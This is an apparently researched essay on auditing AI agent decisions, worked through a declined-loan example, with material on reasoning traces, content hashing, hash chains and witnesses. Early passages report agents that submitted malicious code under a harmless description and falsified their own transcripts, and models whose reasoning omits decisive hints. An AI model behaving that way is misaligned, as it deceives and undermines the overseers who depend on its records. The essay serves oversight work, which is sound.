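One of the AI reader's errors is also relevant to the summaries that customers receive. An agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. They could discover the problem by comparing the account with the original transcript, but a lender that receives only a summary couldn't do this.

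The public also has only part of the evidence. OpenAI limited the investigators to quoting 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others.

### Does the reasoning show why the model decided?

METR has argued for the value of reasoning text since before this incident. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes using the text to detect models that cheated in its tests. The models' reasoning indicated that they knew users would not want this behavior. Tool calls alone can show that a model took a shortcut, but usually not whether it understood that the shortcut was forbidden.

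The main objection is that a model can leave out something that affected its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Neither model is current, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the lender's agent, but the results show that reasoning can look complete and still omit a decisive influence.

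The employer's web page could have affected the loan decision in the same way. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that it counted against the applicant, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. If a model mentions such an influence 25% of the time, and never mentions one that had no effect, the probability that the page mattered is now

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43.

The omission lowered her estimate only from 50% to 43%. If she had instead read in the reasoning that the page raised doubts about the applicant's job, she would have much stronger evidence, though not proof.

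Reasoning is probably better evidence of a long plan, as in the Hugging Face attack, than of a small bias. A model can use a hint in a single step without writing anything about it, but an agent that works with others for hours has to keep track of plans, results and requests, and much of this has to pass through text. In that attack, the messages and actions also supported what the agents had written about their motives, so the investigators did not have to take the reasoning on trust.

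A model's written reasoning can support a conclusion about its motive only if the model doesn't write it to mislead the reader. Many of the Hugging Face agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If training had rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable, an auditor couldn't assume that its reasoning was undisguised.

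In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a legal essay on US agencies' use of AI, Ping worries that visible reasoning can make a bad decision more convincing. Ping cites research in which models began with sound steps but changed course at the end, and a study that found step-by-step reasoning hid some of the usual signs of a false answer. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, especially when the explanation sounds plausible.

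A stored copy of the raw reasoning shows that the model generated this text on day 0 and, usually, that the text was part of the input for later tokens, including the decision. Over several turns, whether earlier reasoning stays in the input depends on the settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its older models use only reasoning from the current turn. In each response, OpenAI reports which mode applied, and the lender should record it. Anthropic's service may also remove reasoning blocks or switch reasoning off without an error if a customer changes the settings partway through a turn.

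The reasoning text may not be the full cause of the decision. The model computes each token from its entire input, but the reasoning records only the words the model produced. Causes can be hard to find even in a complete log. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures by groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

### Asking the model to explain itself later

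If nobody kept the reasoning, the officer might give the model the application and the decline and ask why it made that decision. The model would generate its answer from different input. On day 0 the model produced its reasoning z from the material x, and then the decision y from both:

z ~ P(z | x) and y ~ P(y | x, z).

In month 18, it produces an explanation e from the material, the decision and the officer's question q:

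e ~ P(e | x, y, q).

The last expression does not include the original reasoning z. Declining the loan did not change the model's weights, so the model has no memory of doing it. When someone shows it the decision, it can only write a plausible reason for it, much as a different model could.

Suppose the agent had processed this application many times, and 70% of the declines had followed from the debt ratio and 30% from the employer's web page. A model given these proportions would be most accurate if it named the debt ratio every time. It would explain 70% of the declines correctly and get the other 30% wrong, and those are the ones for which an applicant would most need an accurate explanation. In practice the model doesn't have the proportions, and the lender has already given the debt ratio as the reason in its message to the applicant, which makes the model even more likely to repeat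 it.

If the lender had kept the encrypted block and the service still accepted it, the model could use its earlier reasoning when it answered. Its explanation would then have a better basis, but it would still be new text, and the officer could not compare it with the original reasoning.

A later explanation can still be useful. It might lead the officer to an exception for guarantors in the policy, which she could then check against the stored passages. But she should treat it as a suggestion about where to look, and the lender should label it with its date and the model that wrote it, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the original decision.

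### The reasons an agency gave at the time

The US rule against reasons supplied afterwards comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission decision about a company's reorganisation. The Commission had relied on earlier court rulings, which the Court found did not support its decision. Government lawyers then defended the decision by citing the Commission's own experience. The Court refused to consider this argument because the Commission had not relied on it when it acted. The Commission later reconsidered, reached the same result for new reasons, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

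An agency can therefore make a new decision with better reasons, but it can't attach those reasons to the old one. Likewise, the lender may review the application again in month 18 and decline it on grounds it states openly, but it should not have a model write those grounds and then present them as the reasons from day 0.

Ping applies the *Chenery* rule to AI and concludes that a model's explanation should match the process that actually led to its decision. This is a stricter standard than courts usually apply to people. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court objected that a cabinet secretary had been questioned about how he reached a decision, and courts still rarely look into an official's private thinking. In the loan case, the lender's message to the applicant is the closest equivalent to an agency's stated reasons, and the model's reasoning is closer to an official's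 private notes.

Courts make exceptions when they have grounds to suspect that the stated reason is not the real one. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested the explanation was contrived. Internal documents were important because they did not fit the official account.

Under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for declining credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. This requirement is in one way stricter than the *Chenery* rule. If the message cites the debt ratio but the agent declined the loan because of the employer's web page, the message is inaccurate even if the debt ratio would have justified the decline. The stored policy and figures would support the message, so the agent's reasoning may be the only document in the file that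 contradicts it.

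## Naming stored evidence by its hash

Suppose that on day 0 the lender copied the policy passages, the bureau's response, the employer's web page and whatever reasoning the provider returned. By month 18, staff may have renamed folders, moved files and replaced the database. The decision record must refer to each copy in a way that still works after these changes and lets the appeals officer check that she has the right text. Content addressing does both by computing each copy's name from its contents.

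The name comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same data always gives the same value, and even a small change gives a completely different one. The manual for Git, a program for tracking versions of files, shows this with an older function, SHA-1. The hash of a file containing "version 1" begins 83baae61, and that of a file containing "version 2" begins 1f7a7a47.

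To store a passage, the lender's software hashes it and files it under that hash, which is its content address. In month 18 the officer retrieves the text stored at that address, hashes it and compares the new hash with the address. If anyone has changed even a comma, the two won't match. Someone who can edit both the store and the decision record could still replace the text and its hash, so the record needs its own protection.

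Two different texts can have the same hash, because there are more possible texts than hashes. With SHA-256, the chance of this happening by accident anywhere in a store of a trillion items is about 4 in 10⁵⁴. Deliberate matches are a more serious concern. In 2017, researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest lender using SHA-1 could prepare two such versions of a document and later show the officer the more convenient one. Nobody is known to have produced such a pair for SHA-256.

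### How a content address differs from other names

Anyone can save new text under an old file name, such as "lending-policy.pdf", and the owner of a website can change what a link leads to. A version number is more informative, but it depends on people changing it whenever they change the text. If an employee corrected the debt limit in version 7 and forgot to change the version number, the lender would have two policies called version 7, but their hashes would differ.

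A content address also avoids the problem with passage identifiers that point into a search index. As tianpan.co explains, rebuilding the index gives the old text new embeddings, but a separate store can still supply that text under the same hash. Naming data by its hash is older than AI agents. *Naming Things with Hashes* (Farrell, Kutscher and colleagues, 2013) defined a type of web identifier that contains the hash of the item it refers to.

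But the officer can't tell from a hash what a text is or whether anyone approved it, so the lender should record the version number too. ContextNest, Sulpovar and colleagues' document system, uses both. Each entry in a document's history has a hash that covers its content, author, time and version number, and a reference can specify one version. The officer can use the version number to identify the policy the agent used and the hash to check its wording.

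### Giving the bureau's response a standard form

Services often send data in JSON, a text format that gives each value a name, or key. Suppose the bureau sends this response on day 0:

`{"score": 612, "file": "A-1042", "utilisation": 0.70}`

In month 18, the officer asks the bureau for its own copy, and its newer software writes:

`{"file":"A-1042","utilisation":0.7,"score":612}`

The facts are the same, but the bytes differ, so the hashes do too. The officer might wrongly suspect that someone had altered the score. Key order alone can change the hash, and software can write a response with ten keys in about 3.6 million orders.

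The solution is to convert both copies to a canonical form, which is a single agreed way of writing the same data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785, defines one. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the keys, leaves lists in their original order and writes each number in a fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. The scheme is not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

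The lender's software would then take these steps:

1. It puts the response into canonical form: `{"file":"A-1042","score":612,"utilisation":0.7}`.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of those bytes.
3. It saves the bytes in the store under that hash.
4. It writes the hash in the decision record, with a label such as "credit-bureau response" and the time.

The bureau's later copy has the same canonical form, so the officer gets the same hash. Software that replays a decision similarly needs a matching hash to look up the recorded response to a request.

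However, canonical form can remove real differences. JCS treats numbers as most web browsers do, with about 16 significant digits. If the bureau wrote its reference numbers as plain numbers, 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992, and responses about two different people could get the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require software to write such long numbers, and sums of money, as text in quotation marks, but the lender can't make the bureau do this.

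Canonical form can also fail to remove differences that don't matter. If a program interprets a date before JCS processes it, 07:45:10 may become 07:45:10.000, which changes the hash. Many accented letters can be encoded in two ways, and JCS doesn't convert one to the other, so the same text can produce different hashes.

The lender should therefore also store the original bytes the agent program received, under their own hash, because a model given the keys in a different order might respond differently. The officer can compute the canonical form from the original at any time, but she can't recover the original from the canonical form. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the same principle to agents' memory, where an operator can rebuild a processed version from an untouched record but can't restore what a rewrite removed. Web pages, policy passages and reasoning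 aren't JSON, so the lender can just hash their original bytes.

### One hash for the whole decision

A decision record might list dozens of hashes. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, combines them into one. Suppose a, b, c and d are the policy passages, the bureau's response, the employer's web page and the reasoning. If H is the hash function and the plus signs join two values end to end, then

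h_ab = H(H(a) + H(b)),

h_cd = H(H(c) + H(d)),

root = H(h_ab + h_cd).

Changing the score in b changes H(b), then h_ab, then the root. The root therefore identifies the entire bundle, and anyone who has the root can detect a change to any part.

The tree also lets the lender prove that one item belongs to the bundle without showing the others. To show a regulator only the bureau's response, the lender would hand over b, H(a) and h_cd. The regulator hashes b, combines the result with H(a), combines that with h_cd, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the size of the bundle. A bundle of eight items needs three, and a tree covering 100,000 decisions needs at most 17.

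Git uses a similar structure with three kinds of object. A blob contains a file's content but not its name. A tree lists file names with the hashes of their blobs, and can also include the hashes of other trees. A commit contains the hash of the top tree, the author, the time, a message and the hash of the previous commit, which makes the history a form of hash chain. A commit's hash thus identifies every file in the project at that moment.

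For the loan, each piece of evidence would be a blob. A tree would label the blobs "policy passage 1", "bureau response" and so on, and a commit would record when the agent made the decision and which program it was running.

Git also stores identical files only once. In the manual's example, a user saves a file, changes it, then puts the old version in a new folder called "bak". Git doesn't store a second copy of the old version, because the folder can refer to the existing blob.

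An auditor needs to know exactly what goes into each hash. Git, for example, adds a short header with the object's type and length before hashing a file, so someone who hashes only the file's contents will get a different value even if the file is unchanged. The decision record should therefore name the hash function and describe any header or canonical form.

### Pointer, hash or copy

A log entry about the employer's web page could contain a link, a hash of the text, or a hash together with a copy of the text. These give the officer very different evidence in month 18:

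| What the lender kept | The page is unchanged | The page has changed | Nobody else has the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | She can read it but can't confirm that it is the same | She may read the new text as if it were the old | She has no evidence of the content |
| Hash only | She can read it and confirm that it is the same | She can tell that it changed, but not how | She can only test guesses |
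| Hash and copy | She can read and check the copy | She can read and check the copy | She can read and check the copy |

The officer needs a copy of the text to be sure she can reconstruct what the agent read, because a hash is too small to contain it. There are 256²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 2,000 bytes but only 256³² SHA-256 hashes, so each hash corresponds to a vast number of texts, many of which would read like an ordinary policy passage or web page. Even with unlimited computing power, the officer could not determine from the hash alone which of them the agent had received.

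A hash can still be useful when someone else has kept the text. Suppose the lender has version 7 of its policy in an archive but stored only the hash of the passage that the agent retrieved. The officer doesn't know whether the passage included the exception for guarantors. If the policy is 50,000 characters long and no passage exceeds 2,000, there are at most 100 million possible passages. A computer could hash all of them within minutes and find the one that matches. This would work only if the archived policy matched, character for character, the text that the software split into passages.

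Web pages are harder to match. A page may include the date, an advertisement or a code unique to each visitor, so an archive's copy will probably have a different hash even if the staff list is identical. Hashing only the readable text would help, but one changed word would still prevent a match, and the hashes would not show how similar the two pages were.

The same limitation applies when a contract stops the lender from keeping a search service's answer. A hash, if the contract allows one, could confirm a copy that the applicant produced later, but the search provider is unlikely to have a copy.

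### A log format that stores hashes instead of evidence

Some proposals deliberately leave out the evidence to protect privacy. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format for AI agents in which each record describes one event, such as a tool call or a decision. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it has no standing as a standard. The August 2026 version is labelled as work in progress and expires in February 2027. Its heading lists it as intended to become a standard, but the official tracker showed no intended status for the March version and no working group or other stream behind it.

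Sharif prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the records. The record of a tool response must contain a hash of the response and may include its size. The record of a decision may contain a hash of the reasoning, a confidence score and the name of the policy that applied.

If the lender had used this format, the officer could see when the agent called the credit bureau, whether the call succeeded or timed out, and when the decision followed. If the lender had filled in the optional fields, she could also see which model it used and whether an employee overrode the result. If the bureau supplied its copy of the response, she could check that copy against the hash.

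But she couldn't read the score, the policy passages, the web page or the reasoning, so she couldn't tell whether the agent had calculated the applicant's debts as 38% or 42% of income, or whether the web page had counted against the applicant. Sharif lists the reasoning hash among the features that support explainability, but the hash doesn't help someone understand a decision if they don't have the reasoning.

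Even if the officer obtained copies, she might have trouble verifying them. Sharif requires JCS for the hashes that link one record to the next, but does not specify a canonical form for tool responses, so a reordered key could prevent a match. The format also has an optional "content fingerprint", a single hash of an action's input, output and reasoning. She would need all three to check any one of them against the fingerprint. A Merkle tree would let her check each one separately.

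Sharif lets an operator keep raw data in a separate system for debugging, linked to the record by its identifier. A lender that did this for every decision would have both hashes and copies, and the log would be a useful index to them. However, the draft does not require the lender to keep this data, and it does not say how long the data should be kept.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

Storing only hashes also doesn't always protect privacy. Sharif states that nobody can recover the original data from a content fingerprint, which is true of a long, unpredictable text but not of a value with few possibilities.

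US credit scores commonly range from 300 to 850, which gives 551 possible values. If a log contained the hash of the score alone, anyone could identify the score in less than a second by hashing all 551 values and seeing which one matched.

A reader can easily identify three of the hashed values in the sample log in Sharif's draft by hashing a few obvious guesses. One input hash begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". The reasoning hash begins 6b86b273ff34fce1, as does the hash of the single character "1". Another begins e3b0c44298fc1c14, as does the hash of empty data. These values are presumably placeholders.

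Larger sets of values are also vulnerable. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), by staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, explains that a computer can find the Social Security number behind a hash in seconds by trying the possibilities. It also describes the agency's case against the online counselling service BetterHelp, which had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According to the FTC, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned which people were seeking counselling.

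Hashing the whole bureau response instead of the score makes guessing harder, but perhaps not by much. An employee who knows the format and the applicant's details may be missing only the score and the exact time of the response. If the employee knows the time to the nearest minute and the response records it in milliseconds, there are 60,000 possible times and 551 possible scores, or about 33 million combinations. An ordinary computer can try them all in seconds. A long random code in the response would prevent this, as long as the employee didn't know it.

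Keeping only the hash of the evidence can therefore be a problem for both the auditor and the applicant. The officer can't recover a long policy passage from its hash, but a curious employee may be able to recover the applicant's private credit score.

### Adding a secret random value

The usual protection is to add a random value, called a salt, before hashing:

h = SHA-256(s + x),

where x is the data, s is the salt and the plus sign joins them. With a random salt of 16 bytes, someone who wanted to test the 551 scores would also have to guess which of about 3 × 10³⁸ salts the lender had used. All salts should have the same length, so that nobody can later dispute where the salt ends and the data begins.

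The salt must stay secret, because if the log showed it next to the hash of a credit score, an attacker would again need only 551 guesses. Websites often store a salt next to each hashed password, but they do so to stop an attacker from using one ready-made list of hashes against every account. The lender should keep the salt with the stored response, where the same access rules protect both. Sharif's format includes an optional random value in each record to detect duplicates. This value doesn't prevent guessing, because it appears openly in the log and isn't part of the response hash.

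Salting complicates checks because the officer needs the salt to confirm any copy. If the lender loses the salt, the hash becomes useless as evidence. The bureau can't compare its own copy with the lender's hash unless the lender reveals the salt. But if the lender has to erase the response, it can destroy the salt too, and nobody can then test guesses against the remaining hash.

Salting can also increase storage. If the lender gives every copy of a policy passage a different salt, the copies get different addresses and the store keeps them all. The lender can avoid this by salting only material about applicants, such as bureau responses and reasoning. Policy passages aren't private and appear in many decisions, so copies of the same passage can share one unsalted address.

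Merkle trees need the same precaution. When the lender gives a regulator H(a) to prove that b belongs to the bundle, it also lets the regulator test guesses about a. If a contains something easy to guess, the lender should salt it before building the tree.

### How much space does the evidence need?

As an illustration, suppose the lender makes 100,000 decisions, and each uses eight policy passages of 2 kilobytes (kB). Saving every passage every time would take 1.6 gigabytes (GB). If only 20,000 of the passages are distinct, storing each one once takes 40 megabytes (MB). The decision records also need 25.6 MB for 800,000 hashes of 32 bytes each.

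Service responses and reasoning hardly ever repeat, because they contain details of one applicant at one time. Suppose each decision has 30 kB of responses and 8 kB of reasoning:

| Material for 100,000 decisions | A new copy every time | Each distinct item once |
|---|---|---|
| Policy passages | 1.6 GB | 0.07 GB, including hashes |
| Service responses | 3.0 GB | 3.0 GB |
| Reasoning | 0.8 GB | 0.8 GB |
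| Total | 5.4 GB | About 3.9 GB |

Content addressing reduces the space needed for passages by about 96%, but total storage by only 28%. The saving also depends on passages repeating exactly. If the agent program writes the applicant's name or the date into each passage before hashing it, every copy becomes distinct. The software should hash the policy text first and store the additions separately.

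Compression could shrink the responses further. Sharif estimates that JSON logs typically compress to a fifth to a tenth of their size, although a bureau's responses may be less repetitive than a log. The lender should hash the responses before compressing them, as Git does, because another version of the compression software might produce different bytes from the same text.

These numbers weaken the financial argument for discarding evidence. tianpan.co reports that teams often keep only passage identifiers and scores because this cuts the cost about fifty-fold. In the illustration, storing only the passages' hashes would take 25.6 MB instead of 1.6 GB, a 62-fold reduction. Keeping the text as well would add only 40 MB.

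The responses and reasoning bring the total to about 39 kB per decision. Sharif estimates that one log record with optional fields takes up to 2 kB, so a decision with 12 logged events could need up to 24 kB for the log, not counting the evidence. A company that made a million such decisions a month would add about 460 GB of evidence a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

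## Append-only stores and capture at the moment of execution

The appeals officer can check a stored copy against the hash in the decision record, but this proves little if someone could have changed both. The lender therefore needs an append-only store, where software can add entries but nobody can change or remove them, at least for a fixed time.

Vendors often call such storage "immutable", but immutability is only one of three properties an auditor has to ask about. Nobody can change an immutable record. People can change a tamper-evident record, but a check will reveal the change. A complete record contains everything the auditor needs. A store can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if the lender locks a file that contains the policy passages but not the credit score, the file is immutable but incomplete.

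### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident. Suppose the lender's log has three entries:

1. The credit bureau returned a score of 612.
2. The program gave the model a passage from version 7 of the lending policy.
3. The agent declined the loan.

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the text of these entries, and s a fixed starting value. The program stores a hash with each entry:

h₁ = H(s + e₁),

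h₂ = H(h₁ + e₂),

h₃ = H(h₂ + e₃).

Suppose an employee changes "version 7" to "version 6" in entry 2. When the officer recalculates the hashes, entry 1 still matches, but entry 2 doesn't. Entry 3 doesn't match either, because its hash depends on the hash of entry 2. She can tell that the mismatch starts at entry 2, but not what the entry used to say. Removing entry 2 would also cause a mismatch at entry 3.

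But if the employee deletes entry 3, the two remaining entries still match their hashes, and the log looks like it came from a run that stopped before reaching a decision. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reports this limit in a system that filters what an AI assistant can see during screen sharing and keeps a hash-chained log of its own actions. The system's checking function accepts a log with its last entries cut off, and even an empty one.

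How much this matters depends on how the lender organises its log. If it keeps one chain for all decisions, thousands of entries will follow the decline by month 18, and an employee would have to delete all of them to remove it this way. If the lender starts a new chain for each application, the decline is always near the end of its chain, and an employee could also delete the whole chain without breaking a link in any other.

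Someone who controls the entire log can change entry 2, recalculate h₂ and h₃, and save the new values, which produces a valid chain with a false history. An ordinary computer could do this for a million entries in less than a minute. A hash chain therefore offers little protection against its own operator unless somebody else holds one of the original hashes.

### Write-once storage and outside witnesses

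One solution is write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. US rules for broker-dealers recognise it. The protection depends on who can remove the lock. Some products let a senior administrator do so, and a lender that rents its storage may be able to delete the log by closing its account. The lender could also leave the locked log intact and show the officer a different one.

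A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Sharif makes signatures optional in the proposed Agent Audit Trail format. If the lender signs every entry, an employee without the key can't rebuild the chain, but the lender still can because it has the key.

Guarding against a dishonest lender requires someone outside it to hold evidence. A trusted timestamp provides outside evidence for a single item. The lender sends a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The signature proves that the data existed by that time, so the lender can't write an entry in month 18 and date it to day 0. It doesn't prove that this was the only version, because the lender could have timestamped two.

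A hash chain with an outside witness makes that harder. Every hour, for example, the lender could send the latest hash in its chain to a regulator or an independent company. That hash depends on every earlier entry, so if the lender later changes or deletes one, the chain will no longer produce the hash that the witness holds. The lender can still rewrite entries added since it last sent a hash, so sending hashes more often gives stronger protection. A year of hourly hashes takes up only about 280 kilobytes, and the witness learns nothing about the applicants from them.

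A transparency log is a more elaborate witness. Its operator adds each record to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt showing that the record is there. Auditors can also check that the operator has only added records. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the tree had two entries, h₁₂ = H(H(e₁) + H(e₂)). The tree now has four entries and the root H(h₁₂ + h₃₄). If the operator supplies h₃₄, the auditor can hash it with her saved h₁₂ and compare the result with the new root. A match shows that the first two entries are unchanged, and she doesn't have to read them.

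The log's operator could still show the lender one tree and the regulator another. Auditors can catch this by comparing the roots they received. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) advises lenders and other operators who can't rely on a single transparency log to register their records with several and check that the logs agree.

The table compares these protections for the case where nobody can lift the storage lock and the witness already holds a hash covering all three entries.

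| What the lender does | Hash chain alone | Hash chain with a witness | Write-once storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 2 and leaves the hashes alone | The officer can detect it | The officer can detect it | The store prevents it |
| Deletes entry 3 | The officer can't detect it | The officer can detect it | The store prevents it |
| Edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain | The officer can't detect it | The officer can detect it | The store prevents it |
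| Never writes entry 3 | The officer can't detect it | The officer can't detect it | The store can't prevent it |
| Writes a false score in entry 1 on day 0 | The officer can't detect it | The officer can't detect it | The store can't prevent it |

The last two rows depend on how the lender captures the material in the first place.

### Where to make the copies

The lender can put the copying software in at least four places:

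| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program | Instructions as assembled, tool responses, working notes, text before and after compaction | Anything its programmers forgot to record, and whatever it had not saved before a crash |
| A network proxy between the agent and outside services | Exact requests and responses, including errors | Local files, and changes the program makes to a response after it arrives |
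| A model gateway, through which all requests to the model pass | The text sent to the model and the text that came back | Original tool responses, and anything the model's provider keeps or hides on its own servers |
| The storage layer that holds the lender's documents and databases | The documents and data that the program read or changed | Outside services, and whether the text ever reached the model |

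The differences can change the officer's conclusion. Suppose the employer's web page is 60,000 characters long and mentions planned layoffs near the end, but the agent program keeps only the first 20,000 characters. If the officer has only the proxy's copy, which mentions the layoffs, she might assume the model read about them. If she has only the gateway's copy, which doesn't, she might assume the page never mentioned them. With both copies, she can see that the program cut the page short.

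If the lender can set up only one capture point, the gateway is probably the best choice, because it records the text as the model received it. But if the bureau timed out and the program filled in a default score, the gateway would record that score as an ordinary number in the prompt, with no sign of the timeout, which the proxy would have recorded.

The lender also has to decide how far to trust the agent program's own log. A programming error can affect both the agent's decision and its log, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified tool responses in their own transcripts. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own log may be useful for monitoring but can't settle a dispute with an outsider. They want a separate service to do the recording, and they want each tool to record the request it received rather than the agent's description of that request. In the loan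 case, the proxy and gateway should at least run under accounts that the agent program can't control.

### Writing the entry before the action

The timing of an entry also matters. If the program sends the applicant her rejection and crashes before it updates the log, the lender will have no record of sending it.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system that avoids this problem. The system handles decisions such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. In one mode, it chooses each step, such as retrieving evidence or checking a rule, as it goes. Before carrying out the step, the program writes the choice and the stated reason to a hash-chained ledger. If the program crashes during the step, the ledger still shows which step it was attempting.

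The order also makes the stated reason more credible, because the entry is written before the result exists and nobody can adapt the reason to fit it. The reason could still be a rationalisation, since a language model wrote it in most cases. Ordinary software makes some of the choices, such as always sending a finished document to a step that looks for weaknesses in it.

Seck's benchmark measures accuracy on 11 insurance appeals and whether the system sent its mistakes to a person, but it does not test the ledger. The paper also gives two different starting values for the chain: 64 zeros in the formula and the text "cognitive-core-genesis-v1" in the code. An auditor who wrote a checking program from the formula could conclude that an intact ledger was broken from the first entry.

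Writing first can't capture a response that hasn't arrived yet, so each outside call needs two entries. For the loan, the program could work in this order:

1. It records that it is about to request the applicant's credit file, with a unique number for the request.
2. It sends the request.
3. It stores the bureau's response, or the error, before the model sees it.
4. When the model has reached a decision, the program stores the decision and the message for the applicant.
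5. It sends the message.
6. It records that the message has gone.

If the program crashes between steps 5 and 6, the officer finds a stored message with no confirmation. She doesn't know whether the applicant received it, but she knows where the gap is and can check the email system. Jarmak describes a replacement process that recovers from the same gap by reading the unfinished entry and repeating the action with the same unique number. The outside service then has to return its earlier result, leave things as they would have been after one request, or require someone to investigate.

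This order makes the agent depend on its store. If the store is unavailable at step 3, the program must either wait or let the model use unsaved material. A lender can usually wait, because delaying a loan decision by an hour does little harm. A bank that uses an agent to stop fraudulent card payments has only seconds, so it might save the material on the local machine first and send it to the store later, which risks losing it if that machine fails.

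### How ContextNest stores documents

ContextNest, the document system that Sulpovar and colleagues propose, shows how these methods fit together. Each document has its own hash chain, with one entry for each version:

chain hash of version n = SHA-256(chain hash of version n − 1 : content hash : version number : editor : time of edit).

Changing the editor's name or the date of an old edit therefore breaks the chain, just as changing the text does.

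To save space, the system stores the first version and every tenth version in full. For the others, it stores only the changes since the previous version. To read version 7 of the lending policy, the software takes version 1 and applies six sets of changes. The content hash for version 7 covers only its changes, not the full text, so an officer can't verify a printed copy just by hashing it. She also needs the earlier versions, or a separate hash of the full text in the decision record.

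One document's history doesn't show what else the agent could have read. ContextNest therefore adds a checkpoint whenever someone publishes a document. The checkpoint lists the current version and chain hash of every published document, and includes the hash of the previous checkpoint. If the policy changed at checkpoint 211 and the list of approved employers changed at checkpoint 212, an auditor can reconstruct the combination in force between the two changes.

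Checkpoints also help detect truncation. If an employee deletes the latest version of the policy, the remaining versions still form a valid chain, but the last checkpoint refers to a version that no longer exists. To hide the deletion, the employee would also have to truncate the checkpoint log.

The third part is the audit trace, which records what an agent read. Each entry gives the document's address, version, author and last edit, the current checkpoint, and the time of access. ContextNest can therefore show that the agent received version 7 of the policy, not just that version 7 was available. But the trace covers only requests that go through ContextNest. Documents are ordinary text files, so if an agent opened one directly from the disk, the trace would probably not record it. The trace also records which person or program made each request, but does not prove their identity.

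Sulpovar and colleagues say that their chains protect against an attacker who can write to the storage and edit old versions, but this holds only if the attacker leaves later hashes unchanged. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that someone with write access can change both the text and the hashes. ContextNest also includes a procedure for rebuilding a lost checkpoint log from the document histories. This helps after a disk failure, but an attacker who had rewritten those histories could use it to produce a matching log. Sending each checkpoint's hash to an outside witness would expose the forgery.

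The paper plans an experiment on tampering, which was scheduled but not complete in the June 2026 version. It would try six attacks:

- changing a document's text
- changing an author's name
- backdating an edit
- reordering versions
- forging a checkpoint
- making consistent changes to two related documents

The researchers expect to detect every instance of the first five attacks, because the design guarantees it. That result would show that the software works as intended, but not that the design is secure. The sixth attack is more informative, and they make no prediction for it. The list of attacks doesn't include cutting off the end of a log. A test by outsiders would also be more convincing, because PromptOwl, the lead author's company, maintains the software.

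### Keeping live data instead of its hash

ContextNest originally treated live data differently from documents. For an outside service such as a credit bureau, it stored instructions for making the request but not the response. This kept unreviewed material out of the approved collection. The agent used the response during its session, and afterwards the audit trace kept only the response's hash and details such as the tool and the call's duration.

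That left the lender with a hash of a response that no longer existed. The June 2026 paper acknowledges this gap and adds a "staged" state to close it. When the agent fetches live data, ContextNest would save the full response with its hash, its source, the time and who triggered the request. Each service's saved responses would form a separate hash chain. Other agents could not normally read them, so an unreviewed web page wouldn't become a source for later decisions. A person responsible for that part of the collection could approve a response as a permanent document or "pin" it to prevent deletion. Otherwise, the system would delete the response after a set time but keep its hash so the chain could still be checked.

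According to the paper, an auditor could use this to reconstruct what an agent saw six months earlier, but the default retention period is 30 days. After that, the lender would have only a hash unless someone had approved or pinned the response. For a declined loan, that person would have to predict within those 30 days that the applicant would appeal. New collections also default to ContextNest's "ungoverned" mode, in which staging is off by default, and an operator can turn staging off for any individual service.

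For the promise to hold, the lender would have to switch staging on, check that no important service was exempt, and set the retention period to cover the longest possible appeal. As of June 2026, the developers had specified the staged state but not yet built it.

The specification does not make it entirely clear where ContextNest would get its copy of a service's response. According to the paper, ContextNest gives the agent instructions for contacting the service, and the agent makes the call. ContextNest would then save the response. Unless the call also passes through ContextNest's own software, ContextNest would have to rely on the agent for an accurate copy. A lender could avoid relying on the agent by taking the copy from a proxy.

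### A proposed architecture for auditing agents

ContextNest records what one organisation's agents read. Many tasks involve agents and services from several organisations, which may blame one another when something goes wrong. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. To get a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

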